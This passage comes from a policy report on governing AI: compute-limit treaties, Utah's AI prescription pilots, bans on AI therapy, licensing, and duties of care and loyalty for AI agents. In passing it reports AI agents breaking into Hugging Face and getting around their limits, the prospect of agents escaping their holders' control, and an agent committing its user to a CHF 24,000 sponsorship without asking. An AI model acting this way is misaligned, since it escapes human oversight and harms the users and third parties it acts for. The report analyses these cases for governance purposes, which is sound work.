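| Prices for running models | 3.22-fold | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 10-fold | 1 year |
| High estimate for catching up | 60-fold | 7 months |

Diplomats who met once a year could probably keep up with a threefold rate, but at the highest rate the limit would be badly out of date before each meeting.

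The limit might last longer than these figures suggest if many efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs, because a developer confined to small runs would benefit much less. One study in the October collection accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. Epoch AI finds this plausible but warns that the researchers extrapolated from experiments far smaller than real training runs.

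Developers could also get around the limit by training a small model on a larger one's output. In an early example, this preserved 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computing. The limit would also not cover abilities that a finished model gains when it runs for longer. A treaty that limits training would therefore need regular tests of what models can do and a schedule for lowering the limit.

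### Proposals for an AI agency, and their critics

Calls for international control grew in late 2026. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the chemical weapons inspectorate, urge governments to learn from how they have managed nuclear weapons and infectious disease. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to set up a framework for AI risks with independent oversight by 2027 (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

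Andersson Sundén and colleagues offer a more specific design. Their agency would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when it found something unusual. Some inspections would start automatically, because countries have tended not to request challenge inspections of a suspect with a powerful ally. The agency would have trouble recruiting, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

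Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. They say it also has no essential ingredient as scarce as plutonium, since smugglers move chips and better methods reduce the need for them. They add that a single old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as civil aviation.

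The argument about generality is a good reason not to cap AI as a whole. It is less convincing against a limit on the few largest training runs, which would leave existing models available to hospitals and businesses. The argument about gradual value even supports a treaty, because a country that cheated slightly would gain only a slight advantage. That would change if a small lead let a country use its AI to speed up AI research and pull further ahead.

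Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call treating AI as a countable weapon a "category error", in a passage they say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote. They expect China to cheat while American companies obey the law, and they want the United States to restrict China's access to chips. Cheating is a serious possibility, but their alternative also requires officials to track chips around the world. To check compliance with a treaty, officials would need the same information, plus evidence of how the chips were being used.

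How much evidence is enough is partly a political choice. In 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides failed to agree, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, made worse because better monitoring also makes spying easier. He therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and monitor them without capping them. This would reduce the chance of a surprise, but a country confident of a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

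*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and finds that failures can be as useful as successes. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that froze the current ranking of countries would probably meet the same objection from China.

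### When an agent acts against its own holder

Arms treaties assume that the holder of a weapon decides how to use it. Governments can then make promises to one another and threaten to retaliate if someone breaks them. One proposal that Hatz reviews, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", applies this logic to AI by having rivals threaten to sabotage any project that might let one country dominate the others. The threat might deter a government from starting such a project, but it would not deter an agent that had already escaped the government's control, because the agent has made no promise and retaliation would fall on people who might also be the agent's victims.

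Deterrence can still help indirectly by making governments supervise their laboratories more carefully. But it could also make an accident worse. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without orders, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, China might reasonably suspect a deliberate attack. The American government would have trouble proving otherwise, especially if it had not yet discovered the intrusion.

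Nuclear safety offers better precedents for this danger than nuclear disarmament does. Some nuclear weapons have electronic locks that stop anyone from using them without a code, which protects against disobedient officers as well as thieves. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, countries agreed to notify one another of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. An AI agreement could similarly require governments to report escaped agents quickly, share the logs needed to identify them and shut down the computers running them. Rivals have a common interest in such rules, because an agent that disobeys its holder endangers the holder first. Sharing the safeguards themselves would be harder. Hatz describes research on nuclear safety cooperation which found that sharing complex technologies requires close technical contact and a lot of trust, since each side risks exposing sensitive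 information.

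## Professional licensing: testing and supervising whoever gives the service

Licensing boards regulate people, while arms inspectors look for objects such as uranium or clusters of chips. The boards decide who may give a service and discipline those who give it badly. Utah has used parts of this system since January 2026 to let AI renew prescriptions, and in October it approved AI to write some new ones. Other states have banned AI from giving therapy.

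### How a doctor gets and keeps a licence

A future family doctor in the United States usually spends four years at medical school after a first degree and passes a national examination in several parts. She then works for about three years as a resident. Senior doctors check nearly everything she does at first, then let her do more alone as they come to trust her.

A doctor's state licence sets her scope of practice, meaning the acts she is allowed to perform. Her scope covers almost all of medicine, while a dental hygienist may clean teeth but not extract them. The doctor must also keep studying. Utah, for example, requires 40 hours of continuing education every two years.

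Patients, colleagues and hospitals can complain to the state about a doctor. If investigators find that she fell below professional standards, the state can reprimand her, make her work under supervision, or suspend or revoke her licence. If she keeps practising without a licence, she commits a crime.

### Licensing's assumptions, tested on software

Licensing assumes that harm comes from poor judgement in particular cases. If a doctor with 2,000 patients wrongly believes that two common drugs are safe together, and 1 per cent of her patients take both, she endangers 20 people. An AI system that made the same mistake with a million similar users would endanger 10,000. The mistake might be easier to notice at that scale, and the company could correct it for everyone at once, whereas nobody can correct a false belief in every doctor who holds it. A regulator of AI therefore has to look for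 patterns across many cases, which individual complaints may not reveal.

Second, licensing assumes that one identifiable person makes the judgement. With an AI system, one company may train the model, another may write its instructions and a doctor may sign the result. A doctor's old examination remains some evidence of competence because their skills change slowly, but an update can change an AI system's judgement overnight.

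Licensing also assumes that people who do well in examinations will do well in practice. This is roughly true of doctors. John Norcini and colleagues found in 2014 that hospital patients of foreign-trained doctors were less likely to die if the doctor had scored higher on one part of the American licensing examination. The assumption is less safe for AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The language models they tested identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases on their own. People using those models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people using whatever sources they normally would. Users left out important details and sometimes ignored correct suggestions. The models are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current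 ones, but the experiment shows why a regulator should test an AI system with real patients and not only with examination questions.

Finally, licensing relies on professionals' fear of losing their livelihood. A model has no livelihood, and although its company does, a large company may lose little if one state closes one of its services. A start-up whose only product is a prescribing service has much more to lose, so its incentives are closer to a doctor's.

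### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a medical chatbot. Its Utah pilot depends on a "regulatory mitigation" agreement, in which the state promises not to enforce particular rules against a company for a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The non-enforcement period was 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

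Suppose a patient in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure medicine. She creates an account, proves her identity and photographs the label on her pill bottle. Doctronic's software reads the label and checks a national prescription network for a more recent prescription. It then asks whether the medicine is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the necessary blood tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the software can send her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4.

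The software may renew only medicines on an approved list, which has 191 entries according to HLTH's *Utah Tests AI For Routine Medication Refills Through Regulatory Relief Program* (2026). The list includes medicines that can be harmful, such as blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The software may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

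The pilot resembles a residency because supervision decreases in stages. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions under another Utah agreement, follows the same pattern but must also meet numerical pass marks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

| Stage | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 250 requests; more than 98% agreement required |
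| Doctor reviews each renewal afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests; more than 99% agreement required |
| Doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample |

The agreement requires only 250 patients in total for Doctronic's first stage. Dinsmore describes this stage as 250 renewals of each class of drug, which would be a much tougher test. If each patient renewed one medicine, there would be an average of about 1.3 patients for each medicine on the list, and doctors might never check some medicines before the second stage.

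Legion's pass marks allow at most four disagreements with a doctor in the first stage and nine in the second. They are a clear improvement on Doctronic's agreement, which lists what the company must measure but not the results it must achieve. But agreeing with a doctor is an imperfect measure of safety. If the software refuses a renewal that a careless doctor would approve, the refusal counts against it, and a dangerous renewal counts the same as a trivial disagreement.

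Small trials can't rule out rare dangers either. Even 250 renewals without a dangerous one would show only that the rate was probably below about 1.2 per cent. The third stage may also miss dangers that the first two missed. If the software handled 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a random 5 per cent sample would include at least one of the ten in about 40 per cent of months, and a 10 per cent sample in about 65 per cent. Even when the sample included a dangerous renewal, the doctor would still have to recognise the mistake.

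### What the state waived

Utah's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat Doctronic's software as an unlicensed practitioner while it renews prescriptions under the agreement. The state also relaxed its rules on remote healthcare. For example, unlike a remote doctor, the software doesn't have to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, although Doctronic promised to log every decision.

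The Division also promised not to discipline the doctors whose names appear on the renewals merely for being the named prescriber and relying on the software, provided they don't deal directly with the patient or another healthcare provider. Much of the fourth assumption therefore doesn't hold in the pilot, since these doctors' licences aren't at risk for relying on the software.

The state can still end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic must report monthly on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agreed with the software. It must also report any harm to patients that it learns about. Injured patients keep their right to sue the company. These controls put more of the pressure on the company, which makes sense because the company can change the software and the named doctor usually can't.

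### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It complained that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

The complaint about consultation exposes a weakness in how Utah approves these pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cannot grant an agreement alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, because the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign. The head of the licensing division did sign Doctronic's agreement. But an official's signature doesn't supply medical expertise, and Doctronic itself had promised in its proposal to share the results of its reviews with the medical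 board.

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that Doctronic would have to show that it was consistently safe before moving on. This answered the fear of immediate danger better than the board's point about outdated treatment, because each renewal may look reasonable to a reviewer even when somebody should have reconsidered the whole treatment. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times a patient can renew a medicine before seeing a clinician.

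Pharmacists have raised a related difficulty. An article in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, while Doctronic's software has to rely on what the patient reports. In May, Utah considered whether to require access to records from the patient's regular doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the software's information with what American clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. Many clinicians renew routine medicines without speaking to the patient, so this is the right way to judge whether the pilot makes care worse, but it doesn't establish that either practice is good enough.

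Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to the staged design because human review becomes intermittent after the first stages. But doctors' training has the same feature, since nobody checks every prescription an experienced doctor writes. The objection is stronger if the software changes after it has been approved to work independently, and a sensible rule would return it to full review after any major update.

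Results from the pilot are encouraging but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors and the software disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to mislead the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements to later stages.

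Since the pilot was still in its first stage, these results mostly describe software and doctors working together and give little evidence about the software alone. Doctronic's earlier study is also limited. In 500 urgent-care consultations, the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 per cent. However, the company's chief executive co-wrote the study, and treating an urgent complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term medicine is still suitable.

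### First prescriptions from Nolla Health

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Mistakes with a skin cream are usually less dangerous than mistakes with a blood thinner, but a first prescription requires more judgement than a renewal because no doctor has already made the diagnosis, and other conditions, such as rosacea, can look like acne.

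News reports differed on the doctor's role. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, emphasised the doctor's absence, while Bruce reported physician oversight in three stages. Both accounts can be accurate if they describe different points in the pilot. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, explains that the technology could eventually provide medicines without human review. Nolla's patients therefore cannot assume that a doctor will check every prescription throughout the pilot, or that the AI works alone from the first day.

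The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the safety procedures in Nolla's proposal binding. Any change to them needs written approval signed by all parties, so Nolla can't reduce doctors' involvement merely because early results look good. The 12 months begin only once the service is available to customers and Nolla has notified the state.

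Nolla's agreement makes an important improvement on Doctronic's by barring the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The company must also show those terms to the state before launch. Without these rules, a patient might sign away the right to sue just as the state was relaxing its own enforcement. But Nolla's agreement expressly preserves other legal remedies for people who are "physically harmed", while Doctronic's refers to anyone harmed. A Nolla patient who suffers only a privacy breach or a financial loss may therefore have to argue that their remedies are preserved too.

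Utah approved two other kinds of pilot at the same time, for prescription refills and for pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, also signed contracts to test tools and report back (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which should make the results more convincing than reports from companies that want to keep their permission.

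### State bans on AI therapy

The seven states that have banned AI therapy chatbots took nearly the opposite approach. Illinois, one of the first, passed its law in August 2025. The law lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but forbids AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own or conducting therapy with clients. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

There are two reasons for more caution with AI therapy than with AI prescription renewal. A pharmacist can stop a suspicious prescription, but nobody reviews a chatbot's reply before a suicidal user reads it. The right answer is also harder to specify in therapy. Two good therapists may respond differently to the same remark, so a chatbot's high rate of agreement with one of them would be weak evidence of its competence.

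A permanent ban on AI therapy prevents a state from learning whether supervised AI could help people who would otherwise get no care. In a 2025 Dartmouth trial of 210 adults, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave some participants access to a therapy chatbot called Therabot. Users with depression reported that their symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, a much larger improvement than among people on a waiting list. However, staff watched the conversations, and a waiting list is a weak comparison because it offers no attention or support. The trial is a good reason for more supervised testing, but it doesn't justify letting any company launch an AI therapist without supervision.

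Bans also depend on where legislators draw the boundary of therapy. If a law covers only products sold as therapy, a company can avoid it by relabelling its chatbot. The Brookings proposal for AI companions tries to close the same loophole. Utah took a different approach to this boundary in 2024 through an agreement with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health app for young people. TechBuzz (2024) reported that the app should complement human therapists rather than replace them. The agreement gave the company 30 days to correct the app if it strayed into licensed therapy. That is far too long when a conversation puts a user in immediate danger, although it is generous for fixing a technical mistake.

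### Unlicensed advice and *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

A state can also apply its existing licensing law to a chatbot, as Pennsylvania did against Character Technologies. A private insurer made a similar claim in *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI*, filed in an Illinois federal court in March 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. A woman had settled a disability claim against the insurer. According to the complaint, she then used ChatGPT to question her lawyer's advice, dismissed the lawyer and tried to reopen the case with a large number of court filings. The insurer asked for $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit.

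The insurer is an unusual claimant under licensing law, because licensing mainly protects clients from incompetent advisers and the insurer was the client's opponent. The woman also chose to file the documents, and courts can already penalise people for abusive filings. But a human adviser who drafted dozens of hopeless motions for her would have risked punishment for unlicensed practice, and one purpose of licensing lawyers is to protect the courts. So even if this insurer is the wrong claimant, the allegations raise a serious question about chatbots that draft documents for a particular dispute.

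In *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), Claudia Haupt, a law professor at Northeastern University, gives a more general reason for using professional law. People consult doctors and lawyers because they lack specialist knowledge, so they also cannot judge the advice they receive. The law therefore holds advisers to the shared knowledge of their profession through licensing, malpractice claims and duties of loyalty. Haupt argues that lawmakers should extend the aims of this law to AI because a patient who consults software has the same need for sound advice.

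This is a strong argument for an AI system that knows a patient's history and recommends a particular treatment. It applies less clearly to a general chatbot, which may be closer to a medical encyclopedia in one conversation and to a doctor in the next. Haupt recognised a version of this problem in a 2023 article with Mason Marks. Malpractice law normally protects patients only within a professional relationship, which a person who asks a chatbot about a rash doesn't have.

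Free speech protections are another obstacle. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less constitutional protection, but accepted that states can regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. Sending a prescription to a pharmacy is conduct, so Utah could probably regulate it with little difficulty. State bans on AI therapy are harder to defend because therapy is mostly talk.

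### Proposals to license AI as a practitioner

Some medical and legal scholars would license the AI itself. Eric Bressman and colleagues argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025) that medical device regulation suits software with one narrow use, while an AI system that can handle many kinds of patient looks more like a clinician. Regulators could examine such a system, supervise its early work, limit what it may do and check that it stays competent.

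Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would take a step in this direction by letting AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs. The AI would need authorisation from the state and approval or clearance from the FDA as a medical device. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The proposal to license AI is most useful for describing the tests that AI should pass, but it works badly if the software is the only licence holder. Software can't pay a fine or explain itself at a hearing, and it may have been replaced by a different version by then. Utah's agreements avoid this problem by giving permission to a company for a specified service. A permanent licence could do the same and name the version that passed the tests.

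### Does licensing protect patients or professionals?

Economists have long suspected professions of using licences to keep out competitors. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that even doctors should not need a licence, because restricting their number raises prices and discourages new ways of providing care. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18 per cent more than similar unlicensed workers. Part of that difference could reflect skills their survey did not measure.

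Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that when states let nurse practitioners work with less supervision from doctors, the price of a routine child check-up fell by 3 to 16 per cent. They found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice insurance premiums. Some supervision rules may therefore have raised prices without making patients safer.

A board's members can also have a direct financial interest in its decisions. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop selling cheaper teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board isn't automatically immune from competition law. Critics could see a similar conflict of interest in the Utah medical board's letter, since AI renewals may take paid work from doctors.

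Licensing can nevertheless save lives. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American midwifery laws from the early twentieth century and found that licensing requirements reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 per cent. Training standards varied widely at the time, and patients had few ways to recognise a dangerous midwife. Patients face a similar problem with medical AI today, because they can't inspect a model or see how well it has served other patients.

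The best reply to the criticism is to test each restriction. If doctors and software disagree less often than two doctors would, and patients do at least as well, the case for reviewing every renewal is weak. If the software keeps old treatments going too long, as the board fears, the board was right, whatever its members' financial interests. AI companies have financial interests too, so neither they nor doctors should control the evidence. A regulator should also publish the pass marks in advance, or the first companies to get a permit may become the new incumbents.

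### Licensing agents in stages

Staged autonomy is the most useful part of licensing for AI agents outside medicine. A company could first let an agent prepare supplier payments for an employee to approve. After several hundred good results, the agent could make payments below $500 itself, with an employee checking each one the next day. Later, employees could check only a sample. A new model or tool would send the agent back to the first stage.

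This works only if people can correct mistakes in time. A doctor who reviews a 90-day renewal the next day can still phone the patient before she takes most of the pills, but an employee who reviews a database deletion the next day may be unable to restore the data. Irreversible actions should therefore stay in the first stage, however good the agent's record is.

Defining the scope of a licence limits how much has to be proved from the record. Doctronic's list of medicines is a good model because a pharmacist can immediately see whether a renewal falls outside it. "Helps with office work" would be a poor scope because it provides no such test. A company can use separate software to enforce some of an agent's limits, whereas a human professional can choose to exceed a licence, but OpenAI's July agents got around their limits.

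Revoking a license can also work better for hosted agents than for people. A suspended doctor may keep practicing in secret or move to another state, but a company can stop every hosted copy of an agent on the same day. Regulators would have to check that the agent doesn't return under another name with the same model and instructions. Like a recall, revocation wouldn't stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model, although pharmacies, banks and courts could refuse requests from an unlicensed agent.

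## Duties of care and loyalty when an AI acts for someone

People who provide services owe legal duties even if their work needs no licence. A client can sue a careless bookkeeper or a disloyal property manager without involving a licensing board. Courts have begun to hold businesses responsible for what their chatbots tell people, and several scholars want to extend this part of the law to AI agents.

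### Care, loyalty and responsibility for others

The duty of reasonable care requires a service provider to take the precautions that a sensible person in the same line of work would take. If a supplier's bank details change, a careful bookkeeper phones the supplier before paying. A bookkeeper who pays a fraudster is probably negligent if they didn't check, but probably not if they checked properly and were still deceived.

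People trusted with power over someone else's affairs, such as trustees, lawyers and doctors, owe that person a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act loyally in their interest. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from. She has broken her duty even if the investment does well, because the beneficiary is entitled to a decision that her own interests did not influence.

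An employer is responsible for harm that employees cause in the course of their work. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim from the delivery company. The company is still responsible if the driver was making a short detour for coffee, but usually not if he had abandoned his round to visit a friend in another town. Lawyers call the second kind of trip a frolic. Someone who hires an independent contractor and lets them choose their own methods is generally not responsible for the contractor's carelessness. A contract signed by an authorised representative binds the principal, meaning the person or company the representative acts for.

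### Who could owe these duties

An AI agent can't owe duties of care or loyalty because it isn't a legal person. It also owns nothing, so even if a victim could win a case against it, they couldn't collect damages. The duties have to fall on the people and companies behind it.

Lange would assign the duties of care and loyalty according to control. A developer that decides how to train an agent must not train it to put the developer's profit ahead of the user. A company that monitors and revises the agent must do so carefully. Companies that share control would also share the duties. Users have much less control, although one who gives an agent the password to a company's bank account may have been careless. Lange leaves open who would owe the duties when people run an open-weight model themselves. The person running the model then has most of the control, but a victim may never find that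 person.

A company can't escape liability just because nobody chose the agent's exact steps. Yao (2026) cites California's AB 316 in *Acting with AI*. The law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence, but it doesn't settle how much each of them should pay.

### Air Canada and the German clinic

In the best-known early case, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, a Canadian passenger whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was, in the words of the tribunal that heard the case in 2024, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*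 (2026).

A German clinic tried a more careful version of this defence. Its chatbot told a visitor that the clinic's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They weren't, and two other specialist titles the chatbot gave them don't exist. The clinic said that an outside firm had built the chatbot, that the training material contained no such errors and that no human had decided on the answers. In a May 2026 judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments and held that the chatbot was a technical tool under the clinic's control. The best evidence of that control was that the clinic had easily fixed the problem after the complaint, with a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist".

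The Hamm court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, so it didn't have to decide whether software can be an employee. This approach is simpler than treating the chatbot as an employee and leads to the same result. It also makes the deployer responsible even when another company made the software.

### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

The German ruling against Google, reported in June 2026, dates from 28 May. Google's search engine shows AI Overviews, summaries that a model writes from several websites. In January, someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam. The overview answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It also linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with. The first source the overview cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

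Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating most of these statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation, because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews because people don't need them to use the internet. It also found that the overview was Google's own content, since it contained newly worded conclusions and claims that appeared in none of its sources. The court added that the publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because no website had made the false claims.

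Google argued that users can check the links and know AI can be wrong. The court replied that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if a reader could have learned the truth by reading further. It also pointed out that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The ruling is strong evidence that German judges will attribute an AI system's words to the company that runs it, but weak evidence about the duty of care. The official German text, LG München I (2026), explains that an order of this kind doesn't depend on fault, so the court didn't have to decide whether Google had been careless. The publisher had also complained before it sued, so the court could leave open whether Google must check an overview that nobody has reported. The order is a preliminary injunction and awards no compensation. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

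Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, is a little too confident that German courts are converging on this position under several different laws. The law firm SKW Schwarz finds that the Munich ruling and another German decision take different approaches. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, a Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for an AI Overview, but dismissed the case because the overview wasn't false.

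The security expert Bruce Schneier would go further than these courts. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing their staff with software. He asks whether Visa, which is working with OpenAI on agents that shop for people, will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want. The German rulings concern false statements to the public, so they don't settle who is responsible for what an agent does with its own user's money.

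### Proposals for AI fiduciaries

Lange thinks developers can owe users a fiduciary duty even if their terms of service disclaim it. In his view, a company undertakes to act in users' interest when it designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned and encourages people to rely on it for months. It would then owe them loyalty, competent care, good faith when it changes the assistant, and candour about anything important to them. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, reaches a similar conclusion about conversational AI and agrees that companies, rather than the software, can owe the duty.

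The duty of loyalty is most useful when an AI agent's provider earns money by giving worse advice. Suppose a small business asks an agent to arrange a one-year loan of $10,000. A bank charges 9 per cent interest, while another lender charges 30 per cent and pays the provider a $500 commission. If the agent chooses the second lender, the provider gains $500 and the business pays $2,100 more in interest.

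Erickson would at least require the provider to disclose such a conflict. Disclosure helps someone who is reading advice, but much less when the agent signs the loan itself and the user sees the notice afterwards. Under Lange's stricter rule, a company must eliminate a conflict if it can, and otherwise keep it from influencing decisions. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. Here the provider could refuse commissions or take the same fee whichever lender the agent picks.

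Conflicts of interest over users' time are harder to remove. A companion chatbot's developer may train it partly on how long people keep talking, which builds the developer's interest into the model's behaviour. Lange suggests separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the chatbot's behaviour, with independent reviews and records of decisions. He admits that these measures may not work until engineers can separate engagement from the rest of training. A strict court could therefore find many commercial assistants in breach without proof of injury.

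Lina Khan and David Pozen raised related objections in 2019 to an earlier proposal to make digital platforms fiduciaries. They doubted that a company could be loyal to users when its business model conflicts with their interests, or that anyone could enforce the duty at such a scale. They also feared that the fiduciary label would displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his proposal to long relationships with AI assistants and by presenting it as an addition to regulation. Presenting it as an addition reasonably answers the last objection, but enforcement remains a problem because users can't see how a company trained its model.

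An AI's loyalty to its user does little to protect anyone else. If a man selling a car tells his AI agent that the brakes are failing and asks it to hide this from buyers, the agent would endanger them by obeying. Human fiduciaries have limits on their loyalty. For example, a lawyer may not help a client commit fraud. Erickson would likewise let an AI refuse seriously harmful requests. He would consider how severe and likely the harm is and whether it falls on other people, but he doesn't offer a rule for weighing these factors.

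A harder conflict arises when keeping a user's secret could endanger someone else. In *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case, a patient had told his psychologist that he planned to kill a woman, and he later killed her. California's highest court held that therapists may have to take reasonable steps to protect an intended victim. An AI company would have to apply such a duty to far more people. Suppose 100 of its 100 million users are planning violence. A filter that wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others would flag about 100,000 innocent users. Reporting everyone flagged to the police would betray those users, so the company would need trained people to review the cases first.

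### Confirmation before high-risk steps

Yao starts from a payment dispute that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

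Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would require the developer to build in four things:

- The agent describes any high-risk act and gets the user's confirmation first. An act is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects other people, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
- The agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is when someone may rely on its advice.
- During long tasks, the agent regularly checks that it is still pursuing what the user asked for.
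- The developer or deployer keeps a record of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter.

Under this standard, Heyneman's agent could have contacted the organisers by itself. When they asked for 24,000 francs, it would have had to wait until he woke up and show him the amount and the terms. The organisers might have withdrawn the offer by then, but losing it would have done him less harm than a debt he couldn't pay.

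If the agent committed its user to the sponsorship without asking, a court would examine the record to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. Because the sponsorship was a means to a goal the user had chosen, Yao would compare the user to someone who hires an independent contractor, and would look first to the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit. The user would bear more of the blame if he had knowingly let the agent spend freely. If an agent instead pursued a goal that nobody had given it, Yao would treat this as a frolic and hold the developer strictly liable for the design.

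The standard is practical because a judge can see whether a product asks for confirmation without understanding how the model works. The comparison with a contractor is weaker because an AI agent, unlike a careless contractor, can't pay for the damage it causes. Treating the agent like a contractor therefore protects victims only if a developer or deployer is available to pay. The comparison also doesn't settle whether the Davos organisers could have enforced the deal against Heyneman, which is a question of contract law.

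### Evidence before consequential actions

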